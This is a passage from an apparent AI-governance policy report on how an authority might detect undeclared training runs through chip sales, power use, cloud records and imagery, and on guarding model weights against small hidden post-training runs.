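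Improvements in data would be much harder to slow down. Patel and Han attribute most of the gain in their experiments to better selection and filtering of text, and their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 can do in about seven hours. No system that monitors compute could notice such work. A list of permitted algorithms would not stop it either, because the data can improve while the algorithm stays the same. Patel and Han also mention a suggestion that automated AI researchers could speed up this kind of progress by trying many datasets to see which works best.

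These gains may not carry over to larger models. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for them, because a large model can be trained on a lot of mediocre text without harm. If so, restrictions on large-scale experiments would slow frontier progress more than progress on small models, and so would help least against the small runs that are hardest to detect.

Research limits would therefore give the authority more time, but the detection threshold would probably still have to fall. Even if the limits cut the yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to threefold, the 10^26 run in the earlier example would become too small to detect in high-resolution images after 15 months. That is eight months later than without the limits, and the delay would help only if the authority used it to get better instruments.

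### Which runs an authority could find today

A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 200 megawatts, so analysts would probably notice an undeclared site before training began, and a cloud provider could hardly overlook a customer of that size. This would remain true for some time because, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would take 2.7 years for the same capability to fit into a site of less than 10 megawatts. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would take 16 months.

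To find a run of 10^25 FLOP, an authority would have to compare chip sales, electricity records and cloud providers' reports. Those records are still so incomplete that finding one today would depend mostly on luck or an informant.

Hidden post-training of 10^24 FLOP or less is still harder to find, even inside a declared site. It would be more practical to protect the strong models that make such a small run dangerous. The authority can see the large pre-training runs that produce strong exempt models, so it knows which models to guard. *Mechanisms* proposes keeping the parameters of important models in a few physical locations with very strong security, though it warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. An authority could make such storage a condition of the exemption. A violator would then have to steal the model or train a substitute from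 scratch, using far more chips than the post-training alone would take. Secure storage would not help with models that developers have already published.
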